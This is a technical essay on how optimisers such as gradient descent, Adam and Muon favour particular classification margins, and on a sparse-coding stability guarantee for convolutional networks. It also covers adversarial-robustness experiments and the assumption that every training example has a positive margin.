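This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. No finite weights bring cross-entropy to zero, so on separable data the weights keep growing, and all the gaps grow with them. An example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−gap), so an example with a gap of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a gap of 20. Eventually only the examples with the smallest gaps matter, and the weights become a combination of these "support vectors", which is also the form of the hard-margin solution.

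O* has no maximum here because it grows roughly like log t, but O*/‖W‖ approaches a maximum, where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. This is because any weights that separate the data can be divided by O*, which makes the smallest gap 1 and the norm ‖W‖/O*. The smallest weights that satisfy the hard-margin constraints are therefore those with the largest O*/‖W‖.

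With two classes, this ratio is proportional to the minimum geometric margin, which is the smallest distance from a training example to the decision boundary. Setting w₁ = w/2 and w₂ = −w/2 gives ‖W‖ = ‖w‖/√2, so the ratio is √2 times the minimum distance. With more classes, the minimum distance divides each gap by the norm of the weight difference for that pair of classes, whereas O*/‖W‖ divides the smallest gap by ‖W‖, which is the same for every pair. Maximizing the ratio and maximizing the minimum distance can then give different classifiers, as they do for P, Q and R. Gradient descent approaches the classifier in the first row of the table, which has a minimum distance of 0.89, although a distance of 1 is possible.

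They need not conflict. For A, B and C with zero biases, the hard-margin solution has scores x₁, 0 and x₂, up to a term common to all classes. The ratio O*/‖W‖ rises from 0.21 for the original weights to 0.87, and the minimum distance rises from 0.6 to 0.71. No classifier can achieve a larger minimum distance, because A and C are only 1.41 apart and the boundary has to pass between them. In general, no two weight vectors are further apart than √2‖W‖, so the minimum distance is at least O*/(√2‖W‖). Gradient descent maximises this lower bound, even where it doesn't maximise the distance itself.

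The normalised margin approaches its maximum very slowly. After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t but the margin's shortfall falls only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the shortfall. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training can help long after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 the training error was already 0%, but the norm of the weights still rose from 25.9 to 27.5 and the validation error fell from 8.92% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 1.01 to 1.18 over the same period, because larger weights increase the loss on examples the network still misclassifies. The experiment did not track margins, so its results are consistent with the theory but don't test it directly.

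Several conditions limit the theorem. If training also adjusts the biases, gradient descent, unlike standard support vector machines, treats them as weights on a constant input and keeps them small too. In a deep network, the theorem applies to the last layer only if the features stop changing and are separable. It also covers only the smallest margin, and the average margin may meanwhile fall.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data* (Ravi, Scott and colleagues, 2024) extends the multi-class result beyond cross-entropy. It uses a family of losses from *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification* (2023) that depend only on the gaps between scores and treat all classes alike. If such a loss is convex, smooth and decreasing and has an exponential tail, gradient descent again tends to the hard-margin solution. The proof assumes that a system of equations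 for the support vectors has a solution. Ravi and colleagues conjecture that a solution exists for almost all data sets, and found one for each of 2,000 synthetic data sets with three to six classes.

Lyu and Li (2019) give a weaker result for deep networks, which Ravi and colleagues summarise. It applies to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies every score by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without biases are an example. In these networks, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the normalised score margin. For a linear classifier such a point is the true maximum, but for a deep network it may not be. This margin is also relative to the size of the weights in all layers, and a large value does not by itself imply a large distance in input space.

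### Adam, Muon and the choice of norm

Most large models are trained with other optimisers, and these can favour other margins. Soudry and colleagues compared gradient descent with Adam on a two-dimensional data set with one coordinate stretched twentyfold. Gradient descent approached the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, but Adam did not, even after two million epochs. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so all weights move at similar speeds.

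*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) puts these differences into one framework. It defines the best margin for a given norm of the weight matrix as the largest O* that any matrix of norm 1 can achieve. When a classifier is trained on separable data with cross-entropy, each optimiser below approaches the best margin for its own norm. The rates omit data-dependent factors, and all but the first assume suitably shrinking step sizes.

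| Optimiser | Norm of the weights | Shortfall after t steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fixed steps | Frobenius | 1/log t |
| Normalised gradient descent | Frobenius | (log t)/t^(1/2) |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute entry (max-norm) | (log t)/t^(1/2) |
| Adam without stability constant | Max-norm | (log t)/t^(1/3) |
| Spectral descent | Spectral | (log t)/t^(1/2) |

Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, which keeps the steps from shrinking with the gradient as the loss falls. Sign descent uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient. Spectral descent keeps the directions in which the gradient matrix acts but makes it act equally strongly along each. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Adam's slower rate may reflect the proof technique more than the optimiser. Fan and colleagues describe the difference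 from sign descent as a gap in the theory, although Adam was also slower than sign descent in their experiments.

With two classes, the classifier with the largest margin under a given norm of the weights also has the largest minimum input distance in the dual norm. The dual of the max-norm is ℓ1, so Adam's preferred classifier has the largest minimum ℓ1 distance. It does not maximise the ℓ∞ distance that most tests of adversarial robustness use. With more classes, this correspondence fails, as it does for gradient descent. For P, Q and R, all three classifiers in the earlier table achieve the best possible max-norm margin, although their minimum Euclidean distances range from 0.89 to 1.

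The results for Adam also depend on ε, a small constant that implementations add to the denominator of each update to avoid dividing by zero. Its default value in the PyTorch library is 10⁻⁸. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with five classes, the max-norm margin began to fall and the Frobenius margin began to rise when the gradients approached ε.

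According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, if the step size falls like 1/√t, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², which is about 340 for ε = 10⁻⁸, before constant factors. At that point the classifier still has nearly the best max-norm margin. Getting close to the best Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, or exponentially if the step size falls like 1/t. Training will usually end long before that, so the max-norm result is more relevant for Adam on the full data set.

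Few people train on the full data set at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies Adam when each update uses a single example. It proves that on one family of structured data sets, this version of Adam reaches the largest ℓ2 margin, while the full-batch version reaches the largest ℓ∞ margin. Ordinary gradient descent remains biased toward the largest ℓ2 margin at any batch size.

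Muon, a newer optimiser popular for training language models, approximates spectral descent. If it computed the spectral step exactly, it would maximise the spectral margin. But Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that in two-class linear problems Muon as usually implemented tends towards maximising the Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. This implementation divides the gradient matrix by its norm plus a small constant, then applies a polynomial five times to approximate the exact step. When the gradient is tiny compared with the constant, the polynomial's input is close to zero, where the polynomial is almost linear, so the result is nearly proportional to the gradient.

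Removing the constant does not necessarily make Muon maximise the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues construct a problem with a single training example in which Muon, without the constant and with a fixed number of iterations, converges to a direction that maximises neither margin. They recover the spectral margin by increasing the number of iterations logarithmically during training, with an adjusted constant for the polynomial that Muon normally uses.

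*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idealised results to deep homogeneous networks with smooth activation functions, so they do not cover ReLU. With shrinking steps, Adam without its stability constant converges to a KKT point of the problem of maximising the ℓ∞ margin. Muon converges to a KKT point of the same problem for a margin based on the spectral norms of the layers.

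## A stability theorem for sparse signals and convolutional networks

The minimum score margin O* also appears in a guarantee that small changes to a classifier's input won't change the label it assigns. Romano and Elad (2018) proved this for signals that combine a few elementary patterns in *Classification Stability for Sparse-Modeled Signals*, and extended the argument to convolutional networks. The expanded version, *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, written with Aberdam and Sulam, adds experiments.

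For a linear classifier that acts directly on the input, no label changes if the perturbation is shorter than O*/φ(W), the lower bound from the previous section. The largest weight distance,

φ(W) = max over u ≠ v of ‖w_u − w_v‖,

covers every pair of classes at once. In the three-class example the bound is 0.2, although the true minimum distance is 0.6. It is low because it combines the smallest gap, between classes 1 and 2, with the largest weight distance, between classes 1 and 3. None of the three examples has both for the same rival.

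In a network, the linear classifier acts on features, so we also need to know how far an input perturbation can move them. The sparse model lets us bound that movement.

### The convolutional sparse model

Sparse coding describes a signal X, a list of N numbers, as X = DΓ. The matrix D is called the dictionary, and its columns are fixed patterns called atoms. The vector Γ, the signal's representation, contains the amount of each atom, and most of its entries are zero. A dictionary often has more than N atoms, in which case many vectors Γ reproduce the same signal. The sparse representation is the one with the fewest non-zero entries.

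In the convolutional version, the atoms are m short filters of length n, each copied to every position in the signal, so D has N rows and Nm columns. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, worked out when such representations are unique and recoverable. An atom can overlap only with atoms that start fewer than n positions away. There are m atoms starting at each of these 2n − 1 positions, and the corresponding (2n − 1)m entries of Γ form a "stripe". The local sparsity k of a representation is the largest number of non-zeros in any stripe.

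Recovery is hard when atoms resemble each other. The mutual coherence μ measures this resemblance as the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, with all atoms scaled to length 1. It is 0 for orthogonal atoms and close to 1 if two atoms are nearly identical. Classical theory guarantees recovery from a noiseless signal if the representation has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zeros. But a convolutional dictionary with many filters has a coherence of at least about 1/√(2n), so the guarantee allows only around √n non-zeros in the whole signal, however long it is. Papyan and colleagues proved that the limit only needs to hold within each stripe, so the total number of non-zeros can grow with the length of the signal.

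Coherence compares atoms two at a time. The restricted isometry constant δ_k describes larger groups. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_k)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖v‖²

for every vector v with at most k non-zeros per stripe. If δ_k is near 0, the dictionary almost preserves the lengths of such vectors. If it reaches 1, the dictionary may map a non-zero sparse vector to zero, and two different representations can then produce the same signal.

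Computing δ_k takes too long for a large dictionary, but the coherence μ gives an upper bound. For any k atoms, the matrix of inner products has ones on the diagonal and k − 1 other entries in each row, each at most μ in absolute value. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, its eigenvalues lie within (k − 1)μ of 1, so δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ.

### A forward pass as layered thresholding

The simplest way to estimate Γ from X is to compute DᵀX, the inner product of the signal with every atom. If the atoms are orthogonal, the result is exactly Γ. Otherwise each entry also contains contributions from overlapping atoms, each at most μ times that atom's coefficient. For non-negative coefficients, subtracting a threshold β and replacing negative results with zero removes these contributions, as long as β is larger than their sum and the true coefficients are large enough to survive:

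Γ̂ = max(0, DᵀX − β)

A convolutional layer computes this. Multiplying by Dᵀ slides the filters across the signal, −β is the bias, and the maximum is the ReLU. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) builds a multi-layer model on this observation. In this model, the signal's representation Γ₁ is itself a combination of a few atoms from a second dictionary, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂, and so on up to Γ_K. A CNN's forward pass estimates these representations in turn by layered thresholding, and the final linear classifier acts on the last one.

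Any ReLU network with negative biases fits this description of the computation. The guarantees require a much stronger assumption, that the images have sparse representations in the network's filters.

### The theorem and its proof

Romano and colleagues begin with a single dictionary and an ideal method of recovery. An attacker adds a perturbation E of Euclidean length at most ε to a signal X = DΓ, giving Y = X + E. Among all representations that reproduce Y to within ε, the classifier picks one with the smallest local sparsity, Γ̂, and applies its weights to it. Suppose that Γ has at most k non-zeros per stripe and that O*, computed on the true representations of the clean signals, is positive. Then Y receives the correct label if

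δ_2k < 1 − (2φ(W)ε/O*)².

The proof has four steps.

1. The clean signal DΓ is within ε of Y by assumption, and DΓ̂ is within ε of Y by construction. By the triangle inequality, they are at most 2ε apart. This is where the factor 2 comes from.
2. Since Γ was one of the candidates, the sparsest choice Γ̂ also has at most k non-zeros per stripe. The difference Δ = Γ̂ − Γ therefore has at most 2k. The restricted isometry property gives (1 − δ_2k)‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖DΔ‖² ≤ 4ε², so ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ_2k).
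3. Moving from Γ to Γ̂ changes the gap between the true class u and a rival v by (w_u − w_v)·Δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖w_u − w_v‖‖Δ‖ in size, and so at most φ(W)‖Δ‖ for every rival.
4. Each gap was at least O* before the attack, so it is still at least O* − 2φ(W)ε/√(1 − δ_2k). The condition of the theorem makes this number positive.

The proof does not require Γ̂ to use the same atoms as Γ, so an attack may change which atoms the classifier finds without changing the label.

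Replacing δ_2k by its upper bound (2k − 1)μ gives a condition that we can check:

k < ½(1 + (1/μ)[1 − (2φ(W)ε/O*)²])

The preprint reverses the inequality here, writing δ_2k ≥ (2k − 1)μ. A lower bound cannot show that δ_2k is small. The relation comes from Papyan and colleagues, who prove the upper bound δ_2k ≤ (2k − 1)μ, and with that correction the coherence version of the theorem holds.

### What the theorem permits

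Suppose the dictionary has coherence 0.05 and the classifier has O* = 1 and φ(W) = 5, as in the three-class example. The permitted number of non-zeros per stripe then depends on the perturbation as follows.

| ε | k must be below | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 0.025 | 9.875 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.075 | 4.875 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At ε = 0.1 the theorem covers only the zero signal. A better dictionary would not help, because even with δ_2k = 0 the condition requires ε < O*/(2φ(W)) = 0.1. This is half the bound for a linear classifier that acts directly on the input. That classifier receives a point at distance ε from the clean one, whereas Γ̂ only has to be consistent with Y, so even with δ_2k = 0 it can be up to 2ε from the clean representation.

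The proof supports a stronger result. If step 3 keeps each pair's own weight distance instead of substituting φ(W) for it, the minimum geometric margin in the space of representations replaces O*/φ(W). With a margin of 0.6 instead of 0.2, the limit on ε rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and at ε = 0.1 the theorem allows nine non-zeros per stripe instead of none.

A coherence of 0.05 is hard to achieve. For one-dimensional signals and many filters, it requires filters about 200 entries long. With filters of nine entries, the coherence is at least 0.24, and the theorem allows only two non-zeros per stripe even without noise.

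Such worst-case bounds are stricter than typical signals require. Papyan and colleagues built a dictionary from two filters of length 64, with coherence 0.09. For this dictionary, the theory guarantees recovery without noise for up to six non-zeros per stripe. In their tests with noise, orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time, identified the right atoms with up to about 40 non-zeros per stripe.

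The ideal recovery problem is computationally intractable in general, so the theorem does not yet describe a network that could be run in practice. It also assumes that the dictionary and weights are known, and does not cover how they are learned. The condition O* > 0 is an assumption about the data and the classifier. Later work, such as *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020), adds a different assumption, a positive "encoder gap".

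### The number of classes

Romano and colleagues infer from the theorem that a classifier with more classes is less stable, because φ(W) is a maximum over all pairs of classes and so grows with their number. This is correct if the weights of the existing classes stay fixed when new ones are added. Adding classes and examples then cannot lower φ(W) or raise O*. In the three-class example, classes 1 and 2 with examples A and B have O* = 1 and φ(W) = 1. Adding class 3 and example C leaves O* unchanged but raises φ(W) to 5, so O*/φ(W) falls from 1 to 0.2.

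Developers usually retrain the classifier when they add a class, and then φ(W) need not grow. φ(W) also depends on the scale of the weights, so only the ratio O*/φ(W) matters. In the hard-margin solution for A, B and C, with scores x₁, 0 and x₂, O* is still 1 but φ(W) is √2, so the ratio is 0.71. Much of the drop to 0.2 came from the particular weights of class 3.

The best achievable ratio still cannot rise when a new class brings new examples and the old examples keep their labels, because deleting the new class from the best larger classifier would leave a smaller classifier with at least the same ratio. But training does not generally maximise this ratio, so the trained classifier's ratio could rise or fall.

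Splitting an existing class can make a classifier more stable. For example, no linear classifier on the line can separate a class containing the points −1 and 1 from a class containing 0. If −1 and 1 are put in separate classes, the scores −x, ½ and x label all three points correctly, and every point is at least ½ from a boundary.

Experiments with retrained networks mostly support the claim that more classes mean less robustness. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that robustness tends to fall as classes are added on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), with some random variation. More classes usually mean more training data, so *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) repeats the MNIST experiment with the training set fixed at 10,000 images and finds the same decline.

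*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) instead merges classes into a single "other" class and counts only attacks that move an image into or out of one chosen class. Going from ten labels to six made little difference, but networks with four or two labels were clearly more robust. In the example of three points on a line, by contrast, merging labels made separation impossible for a linear classifier. A deep network avoids this problem because it can bend its boundary around a merged class.

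The decline in robustness also has an explanation that does not involve φ(W). *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), which Romano and colleagues cite in support of their claim, proves a limit on the robustness of every classifier for data from a smooth generative model. With at least five equally likely classes, the share of data points that must lie within a given distance of a boundary grows with the number of classes. As the number grows, each class has a smaller share of the probability and so less room for points far from a boundary.

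### Error growth in layered networks

For networks with several layers, Romano and colleagues replace the ideal recovery method with algorithms that can be run in practice. They state the results for two classes, using the length ‖w‖ of the single weight vector, but step 3 of the proof gives the multi-class version, with φ(W) in place of ‖w‖. They measure the perturbation by ε₀, its largest Euclidean length on any input patch the size of a first-layer filter.

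For layer i, let k_i be the largest number of non-zeros in a stripe, p_i the largest number in a patch, μ_i the coherence and M_i the size of the largest coefficient. If the representations are sparse enough and the thresholds β_i lie in a suitable range, layered thresholding finds the right atoms in every layer, and the error on any patch is at most

ε_i = √p_i (ε_{i−1} + (k_i − 1)μ_i M_i + β_i).

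The threshold itself has to exceed k_i μ_i M_i + ε_{i−1} in order to suppress false atoms. Substituting this shows that the bound more than doubles in each layer, even before the factor √p_i. It also includes a term of at least (2k_i − 1)μ_i M_i that does not depend on the perturbation. A clean input therefore already has a positive error bound, because thresholding shrinks every coefficient and does not fully correct for overlapping atoms. The label is safe if

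O* > ‖w‖ √‖Γ_K‖₀ (ε_{K−1} + (k_K − 1)μ_K M_K + β_K),

where ‖Γ_K‖₀ is the number of non-zeros in the entire last representation.

Basis pursuit avoids the constant error. In each layer it minimises

½‖Γ̂_{i−1} − D_i Γ‖² + ξ_i‖Γ‖₁,

where the ℓ1 norm favours sparse solutions and ξ_i controls how strongly. A standard algorithm for this problem, iterative shrinkage-thresholding or ISTA, starts with the same thresholding step as an ordinary layer. It then computes the part of the input that the current estimate fails to reproduce, feeds it back through Dᵀ, and thresholds again. Running a fixed number of these rounds turns each layer into a small recurrent network with the same number of filters.

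If each k_i is at most ⅓(1 + 1/μ_i) and ξ_i = 4ε_{i−1}, the error bound for basis pursuit is

ε_i = 7.5 √p_i ε_{i−1}.

This bound is proportional to the perturbation, so it is zero for a clean input, but it grows quickly with depth. With four non-zeros per patch, each layer multiplies it by 15, and three layers multiply it by 3,375. Thresholding multiplies its bound by only 4 per layer, but also adds the constant terms. Basis pursuit therefore has the better guarantee only if the atoms overlap enough for these terms to dominate.

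Romano and colleagues also describe basis pursuit's limit on sparsity as less strict than thresholding's. Whether it is depends on the contrast between coefficients, which affects only thresholding's limit. With μ = 0.05 and no noise, basis pursuit allows seven non-zeros per stripe. Thresholding allows ten if all non-zero coefficients have the same size, but only five if the largest is twice the smallest.

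### The power of the sparsity term

The printed results for basis pursuit are inconsistent in how the permitted perturbation depends on the number of non-zeros. For a single layer without convolution and with s non-zeros, the underlying theorem of Papyan and colleagues bounds the error of each coefficient by 7.5ε. At most s coefficients can be wrong, so the Euclidean error is at most 7.5ε√s, and the label is safe if ε < O*/(7.5√s‖w‖).

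The corollary that Romano and colleagues use for their synthetic experiments gives the Euclidean error as 7.5ε, without the factor √s, but its condition for a safe label divides by s. The layered theorem in the 2018 version uses ε_K where the corresponding proof for thresholding uses ε_{K−1}, so it counts the last layer's error growth twice. For s = 4, O* = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1, the four versions permit the following perturbations.

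| Version | Formula | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| Corollary's stated Euclidean error | 1/7.5 | 0.133 |
| Derived from the error per coefficient | 1/(7.5√s) | 0.067 |
| Corollary's stated condition | 1/(7.5s) | 0.033 |
| Layered theorem of 2018 with one layer | 1/(7.5²s) | 0.004 |

The conditions in the last two rows are stricter than necessary, so the guarantees still hold. The Euclidean error bound in the first row does not follow from the theorem it is based on.

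### Tests on synthetic signals

Romano and colleagues compared the guarantees with actual behaviour on signals they generated from known dictionaries. Each representation had four non-zero entries with magnitudes between 1 and 2, and they kept only representations with a score margin of at least 1. The weight vector had length 1. They attacked both classifiers with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which changes every input number by the same amount, each in whichever direction increases the loss.

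The first dictionary had 40 atoms in 100 dimensions. Both classifiers withstood larger perturbations than their guarantees covered, and their accuracy was similar because the coherence μ was very low. Basis pursuit had the better guarantee, but in this setting the conditions for thresholding reduce to ε < 0.25 − 7μ, so thresholding would have had the better guarantee if the atoms had been perfectly orthogonal.

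With the second dictionary, which had 150 atoms in 100 dimensions, the thresholding guarantee fell to zero and basis pursuit was visibly more accurate under attack. The guarantee would have failed for any dictionary of this size, because it requires a coherence below 0.036 and any 150 unit vectors in 100 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.058.

### Tests on images

Romano and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on real images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For MNIST they used three convolutional layers with 64, 128 and 512 filters, followed by a linear layer. For the CIFAR sets they used three layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, followed by an ordinary four-layer network as the classifier. Only the first three layers used basis pursuit. The networks in each pair had the same number of parameters, and the basis pursuit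 version was consistently more accurate under FGSM attacks on all three data sets.

The theorems do not directly predict this result. Each network learned its own filters, so the two had different dictionaries. Romano and colleagues also note that real images need not have a useful minimum margin, and the CIFAR classifier was not linear in the sparse representation. FGSM limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, while the layered theorems limit its Euclidean length on a patch. Changing every pixel by ε on a 6 by 6 patch of an MNIST image gives a Euclidean length of 6ε.

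The choice of attack is a more serious limitation. If FGSM changes a label, a boundary must lie within the tested distance, but a failed attack doesn't rule this out, because another perturbation of the same size might succeed. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes a single step. This is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack on a two-class linear classifier, but in a network the gradient can change direction along the way. Basis pursuit adds several rounds of thresholding to each layer, which may make the initial gradient less useful for finding the boundary. Higher accuracy under FGSM could therefore mean that the boundary is further away, or only that the attack is worse at finding it.

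### Later tests and stronger attacks

Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, tried to stop errors from accumulating across layers. Their "deep pursuit" treats the whole network as one sparse coding problem and updates all layers together, so later layers can correct earlier ones. It also allows skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layers and are standard in modern image networks. With skip connections, deep pursuit was more accurate than layered basis pursuit on CIFAR-10, but the attack was again FGSM.

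Their measurements also show that such networks do not necessarily solve the basis pursuit problem. The networks learned the size of their update steps from the classification loss, and during the last few rounds the reconstruction error rose instead of falling. The estimates were moving away from the exact solution, so a guarantee for that solution does not cover them.

Learning the steps can increase sensitivity. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) compares ISTA with LISTA, a version that runs a fixed number of rounds with learned parameters. LISTA was more sensitive to adversarial inputs. Adversarial training made it more robust but slightly worse on clean inputs.

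Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a much stronger test in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*. They replaced all the convolutional layers of a ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, with sparse coding layers. They then attacked it on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and keeps the total change within a limit, here 8/255 per pixel value. The network was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet18 under random noise, but under PGD its accuracy fell to 0.01%, or 0.13% after they tuned the strength of the sparsity penalty. This network differs from the one Romano and colleagues tested, but it applies the same principle in every layer.

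Hou and colleagues also combined sparse coding layers with adversarial training and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. They designed the "elastic" layers in the last column themselves. Ordinary sparse coding penalises the squared reconstruction error, so a few large deviations can dominate the result. To reduce this effect, they replaced part of the squared error with the absolute error.

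| Adversarial training method | Ordinary layers | Sparse coding | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 42.1% | 43.7% | 52.9% |
| TRADES-2.0 | 36.4% | 34.9% | 47.2% |
| TRADES-0.2 | 19.0% | 15.3% | 28.1% |
| PORT | 55.1% | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| HAT | 53.2% | 54.3% | 59.1% |

Standard sparse coding layers raised accuracy with two of the methods and lowered it with three. Elastic layers raised it with all five, so a sparse structure can be useful. However, the theorems about basis pursuit do not cover the modified problem that elastic layers solve.

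In the same experiments, FGSM, a single-step attack, overstated the benefit of the elastic layers over standard sparse coding. With PGD-AT, the network with sparse coding layers scored 53.9% under FGSM and 43.7% under AutoAttack, and the elastic version scored 69.4% and 52.9%. The elastic version's advantage was therefore 15.5 percentage points under FGSM but 9.2 under AutoAttack.

Other results are more favourable to sparse coding. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) places a sparse coding stage in front of an ordinary network. In tests where the attackers had full access to the network, it reports robustness close to that of adversarial training under ℓ∞ attacks, and resistance to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

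*Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit* (2022) directly tests the role of the margin on synthetic data attacked with a multi-step version of FGSM. When all examples had a score margin of at least 0.3, a variant of basis pursuit that selects atoms in groups classified every example correctly at every attack strength tested. With a minimum margin of 0.1, it did so only for weak attacks, and with 0.03 it made mistakes even without an attack.

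## The assumption that every example has a positive margin

The stability theorem for sparse signals applies only if O*, the minimum score margin, is positive. Romano and colleagues defend this assumption in one sentence, saying that work on CNN classifiers commonly assumes a network can fit its training data perfectly.

### From a perfect fit to a positive minimum

Written out in full, the argument has three premises.

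1. A CNN can give every training example its correct label.
2. If an example gets the correct label and no rival class ties for first place, its score margin is positive.
3. The smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive.

It follows that a suitably trained CNN has a positive O* on its training set. The argument is valid, and only its first premise depends on evidence, because the second follows from the definition of the score margin and the third is arithmetic.

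This conclusion is not enough for a practically useful guarantee. Even with a perfect dictionary, the theorem covers only perturbations shorter than O*/(2φ(W)), where O* is the smallest score margin in the training set and φ(W) is the largest weight distance. Suppose φ(W) is 5 and 49,999 of 50,000 training examples have a score margin of 1. If the last one has a margin of 0.001, the limit drops from 0.1 to 0.0001 for every example.

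The minimum must also include every signal the guarantee is meant to cover, not only the training examples. The third premise fails for infinite sets. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all positive, but no positive number lies below all of them. Finally, in the theorem, O* is computed on ideal sparse representations, whereas training uses the features the network actually computes.

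Romano and colleagues concede part of this when they turn to photographs, where they write that the minimum is "not guaranteed to be nontrivial".

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known evidence for the first premise in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks on the result. A small version of Inception, a CNN, predicted the random labels of 100% of the training images. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about the same as chance. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images.

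"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, where they become n different numbers, and places the threshold of one ReLU unit just below each number. Each unit is then zero on all inputs with smaller numbers. Starting from the smallest number, we can choose the units' output weights one at a time, and each choice sets one more output without changing the earlier ones. With ten outputs that share their ReLU units, this takes about 552,000 weights for the 50,000 cropped CIFAR-10 images, fewer than the 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

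Since the outputs can be any numbers, such a network can give every example a score margin of 1 or 1,000, whatever the labels are. A positive O* is therefore not evidence that a classifier has learned anything about its classes, or that its examples are far from a boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that informative statements about such networks must also involve something else, such as margins, norms or the geometry of the data.

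Some of the random-label fits are only nearly perfect, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes these from perfect fits. The difference rarely matters for average accuracy, but a single misclassified training example makes O* negative. Zhang and colleagues obtained the following accuracies on ImageNet with the larger Inception v3.

| Labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
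|---|---|---|---|
| True | Data augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| True | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Regularisation here means techniques that discourage a network from memorising its examples. Without it, the network still misclassified about 6,000 of the 1.28 million training images. Zhang and colleagues expected that some tuning would let the network fit random labels perfectly, and the same may be true of the real labels. But the network that came closest to satisfying the assumption classified new images much less accurately than the regularised network, so developers have little reason to train without regularisation.

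### Conflicting and wrong labels

No amount of tuning can make every margin positive on a data set that contains the same image twice with different labels. Any classifier gets at least one copy wrong or has a tie, so O* cannot be positive. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports three such images in Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Each appears twice in the training set, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog. The paper also reports one image in SVHN with the labels 1 and 5.

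Conflicts between training and test data are more common. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports 831 ImageNet training images that are exact duplicates of validation images but have different labels. A network that fits the training set perfectly must misclassify every validation copy.

As the random-label experiments show, wrong labels don't prevent a perfect fit unless identical examples have different labels. But if a network fits a wrong label, the example has a positive margin, and the theorem guarantees that small perturbations will not correct the mistake. *Confident Learning* (2019) used an automatic method to flag suspicious labels in the ImageNet training set. When people checked a random sample of 500 flagged images, 58% had a wrong label, several valid labels or an ill-defined class.

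Some of these problems come from the list of classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, and two classes that contain sunglasses. They estimate that nearly a quarter of the training images in the class "tiger cat", meant for striped domestic cats, show tigers. They also estimate that 15% to 21% of validation images contain objects from several classes. For such an image, a large score margin would mean that the network scores one correct class far above another.

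### Large models and few passes over the data

A language model is also a multi-class classifier. Its last layer scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A perfect fit is impossible here too, because the same opening words are followed by different tokens in different texts, and the model can rank only one token first.

Training also usually stops long before the model has fitted everything it could. According to *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), most research on how language models improve with more data assumes a single pass over that data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained models of several sizes repeatedly on the same billion tokens. The loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after 3.6 passes for one with 2 billion, and further passes raised it.

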